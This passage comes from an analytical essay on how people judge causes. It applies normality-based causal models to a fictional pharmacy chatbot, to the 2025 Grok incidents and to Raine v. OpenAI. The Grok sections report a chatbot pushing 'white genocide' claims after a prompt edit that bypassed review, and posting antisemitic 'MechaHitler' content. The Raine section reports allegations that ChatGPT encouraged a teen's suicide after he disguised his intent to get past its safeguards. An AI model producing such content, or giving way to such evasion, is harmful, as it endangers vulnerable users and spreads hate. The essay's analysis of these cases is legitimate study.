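In the conjunctive formula, C's causal strength falls as C becomes more normal (abnormal inflation) and rises as A becomes more normal (supersession). In the disjunctive formula, C's causal strength rises as C becomes more normal (abnormal deflation). This formula does not contain P(A), so A's normality should make no difference.

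Earlier experiments had found this last pattern. In them, a character called Alex flips heads, rolls 12 with two dice, and wins a game. When he needed both heads and a high enough roll, people called the coin less of a cause if he had to roll more than 11 than if he had to roll more than 2. When either was enough, the difficulty of the roll did not affect their judgment of the coin. Icard and colleagues built the measure to fit results like these, and ran their own experiments to test its new prediction, deflation.

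P(C) can differ from a person's estimate of how likely C was. Icard and Knobe give the example that when we watch someone work through a hard puzzle, we tend to imagine the good moves she could have made, even if we doubt she would have found them. Similarly, when someone breaks a rule, we may imagine her keeping it because that is what she should have done. They cite studies in which people asked to come up with an alternative to a story more often mentioned common events and morally good ones. Neither paper directly tests whether people sample possibilities at random, but Icard and colleagues point out that the formula could be kept without that assumption if P(C) simply stood for how normal C is.

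### The pharmacy's chatbot

In this invented example, a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The chain has approved a trial in which one chat in ten uses a system prompt that asks for very short answers. The terms of use forbid entering anyone else's prescription, but customers do this in three chats in ten. When a customer enters a relative's prescription in a chat that uses the short-answer prompt, the bot merges the two people's medicines and gives the wrong advice. The approved prompt is rarer than the forbidden input, and neither causes the error alone.

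Suppose first that only frequency matters. In 100 rounds, we imagine the prompt absent 90 times, and the error disappears each time. In the other 10 we keep the prompt, and the input, a relative's prescription, appears in 3, so the error occurs in those 3. The prompt therefore passes in 93 rounds and scores 0.93. We imagine the input absent in 70 rounds, and the error again disappears each time. In the other 30 we keep the input, and the prompt appears in 3, so the input passes in 73 rounds and scores 0.73. This makes the prompt the better candidate for "the cause".

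Now let permission count as much as frequency. Give a permitted factor 1 and a forbidden one 0, and average that figure with the frequency. The prompt's normality becomes (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55, and the input's becomes (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15. The scores are then

prompt: 1 − 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.15 = 0.53,

input: 1 − 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.55 = 0.93.

The ranking has reversed, although nothing about the chatbot or the chat has changed.

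Both scores contain the same product, P(C)P(A), so they differ by the same amount as the two normality figures. When both factors are needed, the less normal one therefore always scores higher. The formula gives each judgment a size, but whether the operator or the customer scores higher depends entirely on how one arrives at the normality figures.

### How to combine the two norms

Icard and colleagues don't specify how to weight the two kinds of norm. They assume only that P(C) rises with a single overall notion of normality, to which both kinds contribute. The equal weights in the pharmacy example are therefore arbitrary, but the input keeps the higher score unless frequency gets more than five-sixths of the weight.

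How we combine the two figures matters more. Icard and colleagues describe an event as abnormal to the extent that it violates either norm, which suggests taking the lower figure instead of the average. The prompt's normality is then 0.1 and the input's is 0, and the input leads by only 1.00 to 0.90. If the rule about relatives' prescriptions is also a minor one, so that breaking it scores 0.5 instead of 0, the two methods disagree. Averaging still puts the input ahead, by 0.82 to 0.67, but taking the lower figure puts the prompt ahead, by 0.93 to 0.73, as if the rule did not exist.

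Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, measured how the average and the ideal each contribute to what people call normal. They asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the number of hours of television a person watches in a day. One group estimated the average, another gave the ideal and a third gave the normal amount. People put the average at four hours of television a day but the normal amount at about three. The normal figure lay between the average and the ideal for 70 per cent of the quantities, compared with about a third expected by chance. In a regression on the logarithms of the group means, the coefficients were 0.70 for the average and 0.33 for the ideal.

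If we scale those coefficients to add up to 1 and use them as weights for the pharmacy, the input scores higher, 0.88 to 0.69. The comparison is only a rough illustration, because permission is not a quantity like hours or calories.

The study also doesn't show that any individual combines the average and the ideal on a single scale. Different people supplied the averages, the ideals and the normal amounts, and Bear and Knobe analysed the group means. A mean normal amount of three hours could come from people who each compromise between the average and the ideal, or from a mixture of people who answer with one or the other. Bear and Knobe also describe a 2016 study by Wysocki that comes closer to individual judgments. Its participants rated how normal a college student's strong political opinions were, and then how common and how good they were. The ratings of how common and how good the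 opinions were both predicted the ratings of how normal they were. That supports the idea that both factors influence what people call "normal", but it leaves open whether people merge them into one quantity, let alone whether they use that quantity when they judge causes.

Bear and Knobe accept that the result might reflect a quirk of the word, so they also studied adjectives such as "large", judgments about which members of a category are typical, and an unfamiliar category about which they gave people statistical and moral information. They report that statistical and moral considerations both mattered each time.

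Samland and Waldmann reject the single scale for causal judgments and explain the effects of the two norms separately. Some evidence for their view comes from studies that Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) cite in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*. In these studies, rules affected people's causal inferences when the information came as a story, but apparently not when it came as figures. If people combined rarity and permission into one number, it is hard to see why the format would remove the influence of only one of them.

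### Ranking worlds without a common scale

Halpern and Hitchcock avoid the problem by not requiring every pair of possibilities to be comparable. They grade each factor by its best "witness", the most normal world showing that the outcome depended on it.

We can write each possible world in the pharmacy case as (prompt, input, error), so the actual world is (1, 1, 1). The witness for the prompt is (0, 1, 0), where the customer still enters a relative's prescription but the bot has its usual instructions. The witness for the input is (1, 0, 0), where the bot has the rare prompt but the customer follows the terms. Each witness removes one abnormal factor and keeps the other, so each is more normal than the actual world, and both factors count as causes.

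Finding the better cause requires comparing the two witnesses. If only frequency matters, the world without the rarer factor is more normal, so the prompt is the better cause. If permission matters too, each witness is more normal than the other in one respect. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's rule of thumb, such worlds are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them. The person making the judgment declines to call them even equally normal, so this differs from a tie.

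In a dispute between an operator and a user, the ranking has an advantage over a formula that always picks one cause. Anyone who wants to name one cause must first argue that breaking the terms matters more than being unusual, or the reverse. Halpern and Hitchcock make a similar point about a lawyer, who would have to defend her view of what was normal. The drawback is that the ranking puts causes in order but doesn't measure how far apart they are. It places the professor ahead of the assistant in the original pen study, where people's average agreement, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 2.2 that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 that the assistant did.

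### When the prompt or the input is enough

Suppose now that either the short-answer prompt or the relative's prescription alone would have made the bot mix up the medicines, and that both are present in one chat. Each factor's score then equals its normality. On frequency alone, the prompt scores 0.10 and the prescription 0.30. With permission averaged in, the prompt scores 0.55 and the prescription 0.15. Both rankings are the opposite of those in the conjunctive version, so the customer's breach now makes the operator's authorised prompt look like the main cause.

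In Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, by contrast, the prompt and the input tie whatever the norms are. To show that the error depended on either factor, we have to imagine both absent, so they share the witness (0, 0, 0).

In experiments by Icard and colleagues, a violation lowered a factor's rating when either factor alone was enough to cause the outcome. This result favours their own measure but does not quite refute the ranking. The experiments compared ratings of one factor across different versions of a story, and Gill and colleagues note that Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, as it stands, compares only factors within one story.

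This assumes that both sources of the error were present. If the customer had entered only her own prescription, removing the prompt would have prevented the error, and the prompt would pass both tests every time.

### Errors that happen only sometimes

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt and input, so a realistic failure might occur in only some of its possible replies. Icard and colleagues describe cases with uncertain outcomes, where necessity could take values between 0 and 1, as a natural extension of their work, but they do not test any. The calculations below apply their formula and assume that the imagined bot generates a new reply in each round.

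If, in the version where the error needs both factors, it occurs in only one reply in five when both are present, necessity is still 1 but sufficiency drops to 0.2 × P(A). On frequency alone, the prompt scores 0.91 and the input 0.71. With permission averaged in, they score 0.47 and 0.87. Under each method, both scores fall by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. The rankings would also stay the same if the bot made the error in one reply in twenty when one or both factors were absent, which would reduce necessity to 0.95.

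This prediction is hard to reconcile with Kirfel and Lagnado's second parking experiment, in which rarity stopped mattering once the truck came at random. The truck's arrival has the same role there as the random choice of words has here, so the formula implies that rarity should still have mattered when both cars were needed.

The disjunctive version changes more. Suppose that each factor alone produces the error in one reply in five, and that the two act independently, so that together they produce it in 36 per cent of replies. If we take away the prompt, the input still causes an error 20 per cent of the time, so the prompt's necessity is 0.8 instead of 0. When we keep the prompt and let the input vary, the error occurs in 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 24.8 per cent of replies. On frequency alone, the prompt scores

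0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.248 = 0.74,

and the same steps give the input 0.62. The rare prompt is ahead again, whereas it was behind when each factor produced the error every time.

The switch happens when each factor alone produces the error half the time. Below that rate, removing either factor would probably have prevented the error, so people who follow the formula should treat the case much like one in which both were needed. Deflation should then appear only for faults that a single factor triggers fairly reliably. None of the experiments described here tested this.

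The result also depends on what we hold fixed. If an engineer replayed the chat with the same random numbers that picked the original words, the error would either vanish or remain. Icard and colleagues do not settle what the test of necessity should hold fixed in general, so we cannot tell from their theory whether people imagine a replay or a fresh reply with new random numbers.

### Correlation as a rival measure

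Icard and colleagues compared their formula with several older measures of causal strength. One well-known measure, ΔP, is the probability of the outcome when the factor is present minus its probability when the factor is absent. In a conjunctive structure, ΔP equals P(A), the probability of the other factor. The factor's own normality therefore doesn't affect ΔP, so the measure doesn't predict inflation. None of the measures they found reproduced more than two of the three effects known at the time, and none predicted deflation.

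The counterfactual effect size model is a more recent competitor, which Quillien proposed in 2020 and later developed with Lucas. It also has people imagine many cases in which the factors come and go according to how normal they are. A factor's strength is then the correlation between that factor and the outcome across the imagined cases. For a conjunctive structure this works out as

strength of C = √[(1 − P(C))P(A) / (1 − P(C)P(A))].

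The table applies both measures to the pharmacy, in the versions without chance. It uses the simple form of the correlation model that Gill and colleagues describe. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025), Quillien and Lucas's version samples cases in a way that depends on what actually happened, so its figures would differ.

| Structure and norms | Icard and colleagues: prompt | Icard and colleagues: input | Correlation: prompt | Correlation: input |
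|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, frequency only | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Both needed, frequency and permission | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Either enough, frequency only | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Either enough, frequency and permission | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

The two measures agree on every ranking, including the reversals, so a case like this could not show which is better. They differ in how the frequency of one factor affects the other's score when either factor alone is enough to cause the failure. If customers entered relatives' prescriptions in 80 per cent of chats instead of 30, the prompt's correlation score in the third row would fall from 0.43 to 0.16, while its score on the other measure would stay at 0.10. The experiment with the coin and the dice found no such effect, which is evidence against the correlation model, at least in its simple form.

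Harding and colleagues argue that a good explanation helps the listener, and they suggest that part of the answer may therefore lie outside any measure of this kind. Suppose a house burned down because it had a thatched roof and there was a drought. The two causes may be equally informative to a neighbour, but if he is deciding whether to replace his own thatch, hearing about the roof is more useful. Likewise, a pharmacist deciding whether to extend the trial of short answers would want to hear about the prompt, even if the customer's breach was more abnormal.

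### When both factors violate a norm

Rewriting the conjunctive formula as 1 − P(C)(1 − P(A)) shows that a change in C's normality matters more when A is abnormal. Breaking a rule should therefore raise someone's causal rating more if the other person also broke a rule. Icard and colleagues did not have this consequence in mind when they devised the formula.

The pharmacy example shows how large the difference could be when the frequencies and equal weights stay the same and only the permissions change. If the operator authorised the prompt, the customer's breach raises the input's score from 0.71 to 0.93 and lowers the prompt's score from 0.81 to 0.53. If the prompt was unauthorised, the same breach raises the input's score from 0.38 to 0.86 but lowers the prompt's only from 0.98 to 0.96. On this measure, a company gains a great deal by pointing to the user's breach if it followed its own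 rules, but almost nothing if it broke them.

Gill and colleagues tested the general pattern in two preregistered experiments, in which both factors were always needed for the outcome. In one, 1,000 people read stories about Sam and Brook. In one story, the two take a library's only copies of a new book. Each might borrow a copy properly or slip it into a bag despite a ban for unpaid fines. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Sam caused the problem, which in this story was the shortage of books. The other experiment had 3,000 participants and used machine parts and an imaginary alien's organs that either worked properly or did not.

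| Effect on the rating of the factor in question | People breaking rules | Parts malfunctioning |
|---|---|---|
| Its own violation, when the other factor conforms | +2.30 | +0.98 |
| Its own violation, when the other factor also violates a norm | +2.75 | +1.55 |
| The other factor's violation, when it conforms itself | −0.88 | −1.49 |
| The other factor's violation, when it violates a norm itself | −0.43 | −0.92 |

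Both experiments show the predicted pattern, though the evidence from the stories about people is weaker (p = 0.019). In those stories, pointing to someone else's breach was about half as effective for a rule-breaker as for someone who had kept the rules. This reduction is smaller than in the invented example, so a company that had broken the rules might still gain something by pointing to the user.

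Sam's breach lowers Brook's rating less when Brook has also misbehaved, even though that is when it raises Sam's own rating most. This rules out the simple idea that there is a fixed amount of causation to share out, because a larger gain for Sam would then mean a larger loss for Brook. Theories based on blame could fit the results only if blame followed the same pattern, which Gill and colleagues leave for others to test.

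The correlation model has more difficulty explaining the results. Gill and colleagues tried 1,944 combinations of normality values, and the model predicted an effect in the right direction for 47 per cent of them, compared with all of them for Icard and colleagues' measure. When the two factors had matching values, the correlation model predicted little or no effect. Its defenders could still argue that the factors in these stories did not match. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking can accommodate the results if degrees of normality replace its order of worlds, but only if those degrees satisfy a particular inequality, which Gill and colleagues do not try to justify.

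The prediction has so far failed for rarity. Gill and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Morris and colleagues showed people urns of coloured balls and varied the probability of each of two events. They found no sign of the interaction (p = 0.55), even when they looked only at the probabilities where it should have been largest. Either rarity works differently from rule-breaking in this respect, or people treat urns as an arithmetic puzzle and judge stories differently. A study using stories about rare events could settle this, but it would have to be very large. Gill and colleagues estimate that even with moral norms, a study needs about 1,500 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and rarity has had less than half as much influence as wrongdoing in such stories.

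## Grok in 2025: a changed system prompt

On 14 May 2025, users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and the renaming of HBO's streaming service, and got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, and X users call on it by mentioning @grok in a conversation. Musk has often repeated the claim of a genocide, which the South African government denies. Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply on the same topic.

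Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer, because a chatbot's replies usually vary and these made nearly identical points whatever the user had written. If the topic returns when the question changes and each time the model generates a new reply, the cause can't be an odd question or an unlucky choice of words, which leaves the weights, the tools and the system prompt. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, two computer scientists suspected the prompt, because editing it is how someone would change a bot's output very quickly without caring what else changed.

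xAI confirmed this late on 15 May in a statement that VentureBeat printed in full. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the day before, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the @grok bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that the change violated its internal policies and core values. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's further admission that whoever made the change had circumvented its code review process for prompt changes.

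On this account, the edit was both rare and against the rules. The bot had run without the instruction until that night, and adding it broke a rule. A world without the edit is more normal in both respects, so we can apply Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking without deciding whether rarity or rule-breaking matters more.

### The review behind the edit

The edit reached users only because one person could bypass the review. The edit and the weak review were both necessary for the failure, so someone could also name the weak review as the cause. It looks like a background condition if we judge by frequency, because the same gap presumably existed the week before, when Grok's answers to questions about baseball stayed on topic. But a review process is supposed to stop unreviewed changes, so one that an employee can bypass violates a norm of proper functioning.

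Gill and colleagues found that supersession is weaker when both factors violate a norm. So if the edit and the review were both abnormal, blaming the edit helps xAI less than it would if only the edit were abnormal.

xAI had also blamed an unapproved edit in February 2025. X users discovered then that a change to the prompt had stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, attributed the change to a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and the company reversed it. In a post that the programmer Willison reproduces in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Babuschkin said that the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation.

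That wording does not show whether xAI had a written rule in February. If there was no rule, or the employee didn't know about it, the first edit is a weaker example of rule-breaking than the second. In Kirfel and Phillips's experiments, participants did not rate people as more of a cause of an outcome when they had broken a rule unknowingly.

Two such edits in the first 134 days of 2025 are rare if we count by the day. They would be more common as a share of all changes to Grok's prompt, but outsiders cannot calculate that share because xAI did not publish its prompts before the May incident. Anyone who followed Grok only through the news had heard of two controversial prompt changes, and xAI had blamed both on an employee acting without approval. A repeated breach can therefore begin to look normal even though the rule against it has not changed.

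Repetition does not seem to excuse the person who breaks the rule, just as it did not excuse the professor who took a pen, but it may count against the company. If we treat xAI as the agent, letting unreviewed edits reach the public was starting to look like a habit, and an agent's own habits raised its causal ratings in Sytsma and colleagues' experiments. After February, xAI also knew that an employee could make such an edit, and knowledge raised drivers' causal ratings in Kirfel and Lagnado's work.

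xAI's remedies mostly addressed the review. It promised new checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review, a monitoring team working around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It did not say what had happened to whoever made the edit, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out. If people name causes in order to find the best thing to change, as Hitchcock and Knobe argue, then xAI named one condition and set about changing the other.

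But a working review would have prevented the replies only if the reviewer had rejected the edit. xAI has not said who made the edit or why. Golbeck suspected that whoever made it wanted Grok to give that response but made a mistake that caused it to come up too often.

### July: an update that xAI called unintended

On 8 July 2025, Grok spent hours posting antisemitic conspiracy theories and praise of Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI published an explanation on the night of 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. According to xAI, an update to other code that the bot relied on had added old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. The update was made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and was live for 16 hours.

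To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed. This is close to the test of necessity in Icard and colleagues' formula, but xAI tested a real chatbot instead of imagining the result. The company blamed three instructions. The first described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people, the second was to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the third was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said that together they led Grok to reinforce any views already in a thread, including hate speech.

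Experimenters can use ablation to find causes only among the things they remove, and other people proposed different causes. On 9 July, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which partly attributes the failure to users' input. Maginative (2025) reported that he wrote three days later that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". This suggests that the cause was in the model's weights or training data. But in August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider that the posts had not stemmed from the underlying model.

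Grok may have needed the model, the old instructions and the users' posts to produce the replies, and Musk and Lim could agree on that while applying different norms. Lim stressed that nobody had altered the model's parameters or training data, so she treated the weights as background and the update as what was new. Musk complained that the model was not as it should be, however long it had been that way.

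The users' posts are a weaker candidate for the abnormal condition. Jonathan Greenblatt, who heads the Anti-Defamation League, wrote that antisemitism was "already completely normalized on X". If he is right, a bot that copies the tone of posts on X will be exposed to antisemitic posts every day, and its designers should expect them, just as Virgin Money should expect the word "virgin".

Another recent change was public. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI updated Grok's published prompt, telling the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to PolitiFact. Fortune (2025) noted that the claims still had to be substantiated. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune that the new instructions explained why Grok's answers had shifted to the right.

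xAI had plainly authorised the line about politically incorrect claims, because it published it. On 15 July, a week after the Hitler posts, it also brought back an earlier prompt that allowed such answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. The status of the deprecated lines is less clear. The word "deprecated" implies that xAI had once used them, presumably with approval. xAI called the update that revived them "unintended", whereas it had called the May edit "unauthorized". Lim came closest to alleging a breach when she wrote that the bug "deviated sharply from the rigorous processes we employ", but she did not identify a rule that anyone had broken.

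The July change was new, but nobody has shown that it was forbidden. If xAI's explanation is correct, the change violated a norm of proper functioning, because the bot was following instructions its makers had retired. If the published prompt line mattered more, there may have been no malfunction either, and the case resembles OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of that spring, which followed the rules.

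The July incident also makes the missing review in May seem less decisive. Lim said that xAI carries out "extensive evaluations" before any update, but these did not stop the July update.

### Which prompt is the default?

We can call a changed prompt abnormal only by comparing it with a normal one, and companies often rewrite their prompts. Platformer reports that Drew Breunig, who writes about system prompts, found many "hotfixes" in a 17,000-word prompt for Claude, meaning passages that dealt with problems discovered after release. One was an instruction to recognise Trump as president, although Claude's knowledge ended in October 2024. Breunig (2026) discusses a later version in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* and calls models and products "a moving target".

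Anthropic's public archive of system prompts goes back to July 2024 (Willison, 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*). Some changes come with a new model, but Anthropic also updated Claude Opus 4's prompt twice without releasing a new version of the model (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). It was also still revising Opus 5's prompt after releasing Opus 5.5, since the prompt's 9 November 2026 entry lists Opus 5.5 among the available models (Anthropic, 2026, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*). Prompt edits are therefore ordinary. The edit of 14 May was unusual because of what it told Grok to say and how it got past review.

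A company can also have several defaults at once. xAI publishes the prompts for both its chat assistant and the @grok bot in one public repository. It also sells businesses what The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok", a version without the editorial instructions. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website exposed the prompts for a range of personas, including one that instructed the bot to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. A conspiracy theory from that persona suggests that it is working as designed, while the same reply from @grok would look like a failure.

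According to The Decoder's summary, the New York Times compared some of these versions by putting 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using system prompts from different dates. With the 11 July prompt, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, although Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. Without a system prompt, Grok gave much more neutral answers. The prompt clearly affected the answers, but the size of the effect depends on which version is used as the baseline.

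The choice of baseline also affects what counts as the cause of the "MechaHitler" posts. The table lists the known ways Grok's instructions on 8 July differed from three possible baselines.

| Baseline | What was different on 8 July |
|---|---|
| @grok on the evening of 7 July, before the update | The deprecated instructions |
| @grok in mid-May, after xAI restored its prompt | The deprecated instructions, the line about politically incorrect claims and any other edits since May |
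| Grok without a system prompt | The whole prompt |

xAI used the first baseline, which makes the old instructions stand out and leaves the line it had published days earlier in the background. That is a sensible way to look for a bug, because engineers want to know what changed since the system last worked. It is a poor way to judge where a company has been steering its chatbot. If the company moves in small steps, each version will look much like the one before, and a comparison with May would show more.

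Restoring an old prompt may not restore the old behaviour. By April 2025, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. In *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), The Decoder suspected that other controls, such as further training of the model, were responsible.

The July posts affected later replies more directly. According to an xAI explanation that Willison quotes, when users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Grok 4's input therefore included replies that Grok had posted the week before. xAI responded by changing the prompt again, and it announced and published the change.

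### When the company declares its own rule broken

In May, xAI had written the rule, investigated the breach and was the only party with direct knowledge of it. It did not publish the internal policies it said the edit to Grok's system prompt had violated. As VentureBeat observed, it gave no names and no technical detail about what had changed. A supposed text of the edit circulated, but it came from Grok's replies, and Platformer warned that chatbots make such things up.

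xAI had an interest in calling the edit unauthorised, because the word makes the edit seem abnormal and the company look like its victim. Outsiders cannot tell whether the employee broke a firm written rule or whether managers chose that description after the outcry. Appeals to "core values" are even harder to check, because a company can say that almost any embarrassing reply conflicts with its values. Lim wrote that the July posts were "in direct opposition to our core mission", although she described their cause as a bug.

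Still, xAI may have been telling the truth. Its statement was also a damaging admission, because it meant that a single employee could change Grok's replies across X. A copy of the policy dated before 14 May would support xAI's claim, as would a log showing who made the edit and which step that person skipped.

Even with those documents, someone would have to establish who had to follow the rule. After the July posts, a group of House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon about its $200 million contract with xAI. They asked what would prevent unauthorised changes to the Pentagon's version of Grok, and whether Musk could modify it unilaterally. If an owner can rewrite the prompt whenever he likes, an edit that would be a breach if an employee made it is company policy when he makes it. The user gets the same reply either way, so the two edits differ only in whether they violate a prescriptive norm.

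Publishing the prompts was supposed to let the public check such claims, but it only partly did. In July, Willison searched xAI's published prompts for the line about offending people who are politically correct and found that it had never appeared there. The line may have been older than the repository, which would fit xAI's description of it as deprecated. But it was in use on 8 July, and nobody could have learned that from the repository that day. Willison blamed xAI's practice of updating the repository by hand.

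Anthropic's archive also has gaps. Chats with web search turned on use versions of the prompt that Anthropic does not publish. According to the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic can also append a reminder to a user's message in a long conversation, so some of what the model receives as user input may have been written by Anthropic.

When a rule is public, outsiders can judge whether it was broken without relying on an internal investigation. In February 2025, xAI said in a draft safety framework that it would publish a final version by a certain date. It missed that deadline, as Platformer noted.

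After the July posts, lawmakers tried to get xAI to disclose more of its rules. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company to explain in writing, by 11 August, what processes, if any, it followed to reduce the risk of its models promoting hate speech. A specific answer would give outsiders something to compare with xAI's account the next time it says an employee broke the rules.

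## Raine v. OpenAI: a user's input and the terms of use

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI says that the user broke a rule, whereas xAI said after the Grok incidents that one of its own employees had. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

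Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began telling it about suicidal thoughts, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The Raines allege that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him instructions, and that OpenAI failed to warn parents about dangers it knew of. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they also allege that Altman brought forward the release of the model GPT-4o to compete with Google, which made proper safety testing impossible. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

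In its answer on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It attributed the harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". It also said ChatGPT had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times and he had disguised his intentions to get past its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

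OpenAI's list of adjectives mixes several kinds of norm. "Unauthorised" refers to a rule, here the terms of use, while "unintended" refers to the product's purpose. "Unforeseeable" comes closest to rarity, but a rare event can be easy to foresee. Very few flights have an engine failure, for example, but airlines prepare for them.

OpenAI also left room for other causes by writing that the misuse "caused or contributed to" the harm, "in whole or in part". The headline of Booth's (2025) article, *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology*, mentions only the misuse.

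OpenAI's arguments are hard to reconcile. Its lawyers say that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, which suggests that he might have died without it. But if ChatGPT made no difference to his death, then neither did his misuse of it. Defendants may plead alternatives, so the filing is not in error, but the conflict shows that the two sides are arguing about two outcomes, the chatbot's replies and the death. The replies needed both Adam's messages and OpenAI's model, so their causal structure is conjunctive. It is much harder to determine what the death depended on, and the court would have to do so from evidence that is mostly sealed.

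### Where the case stands

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raines' suit with 11 other suits in one coordinated proceeding and paused them all until a new judge took over. According to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. At a July hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyers said that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) wrote that the litigation could last for years.

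In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). More suits followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four that an advocacy group expects to join the proceeding, and separate actions by the attorneys general of eight states. The Raines' and OpenAI's allegations against each other remain untested.

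Coordinating the suits may still affect what looks like the cause. In a single suit, people can ask what was unusual about the user. Across dozens of suits, the users differ and the product stays the same, so people are likely to suspect the product. Golbeck similarly suspected Grok's instructions when the same topic came up whatever people asked. Unlike Golbeck's evidence, however, these suits come only from people who believe ChatGPT harmed them or a relative, and so don't show how often similar conversations ended safely.

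### How rare was the input?

In October 2025, six months after Adam's death, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.15 per cent of the users active in a given week, or about one in 670, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculated that this comes to 1.2 million people a week, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so the same share would now mean at least 1.35 million people.

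The input is therefore rare per user but common in absolute numbers. A company that handles more than a million of these conversations a week has to treat them as routine, even though a person who came across one would find it exceptional.

OpenAI's estimate for messages is lower, with 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000, containing explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates considerably. For example, 0.05 per cent of a million messages is 500. If the software caught all 500 but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, it would add about 1,000 false alarms, making the raw count about three times the true number.

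The share of users also depends on the period measured. If the same people had these conversations every week, the share over a year would still be 0.15 per cent. If they were different people each week, it would be nearly 8 per cent, assuming that the total number of users stayed constant. The yearly share must lie somewhere between, but OpenAI's post does not give it, so "rare per user" is a safe description only for a single week.

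OpenAI's post also estimates that 0.01 per cent of messages show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.03 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Even if none of these messages overlapped with those about suicide, the three groups would make up less than one message in a thousand. Much of the rest is mundane. The lawyers who asked for the suits to be coordinated cited a Pew survey in which twice as many American teenagers said they used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 as in 2023. By that standard, Adam's first messages were typical for his age.

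How we describe an input also affects whether it seems typical. More than 300 million people a week, about a third of ChatGPT's users, ask it about health and wellness, according to OpenAI figures in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts is ordinary if we describe it as raising a health problem, but unusual if we describe it as showing signs of a crisis.

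OpenAI did not break its estimate down by age, but messages about suicidal thoughts would hardly be unusual among distressed teenagers who turn to a chatbot for comfort. However, this reference class comes close to making the input normal by definition. A narrow enough class could make any input look ordinary, including an elaborate attempt to defeat a safety filter.

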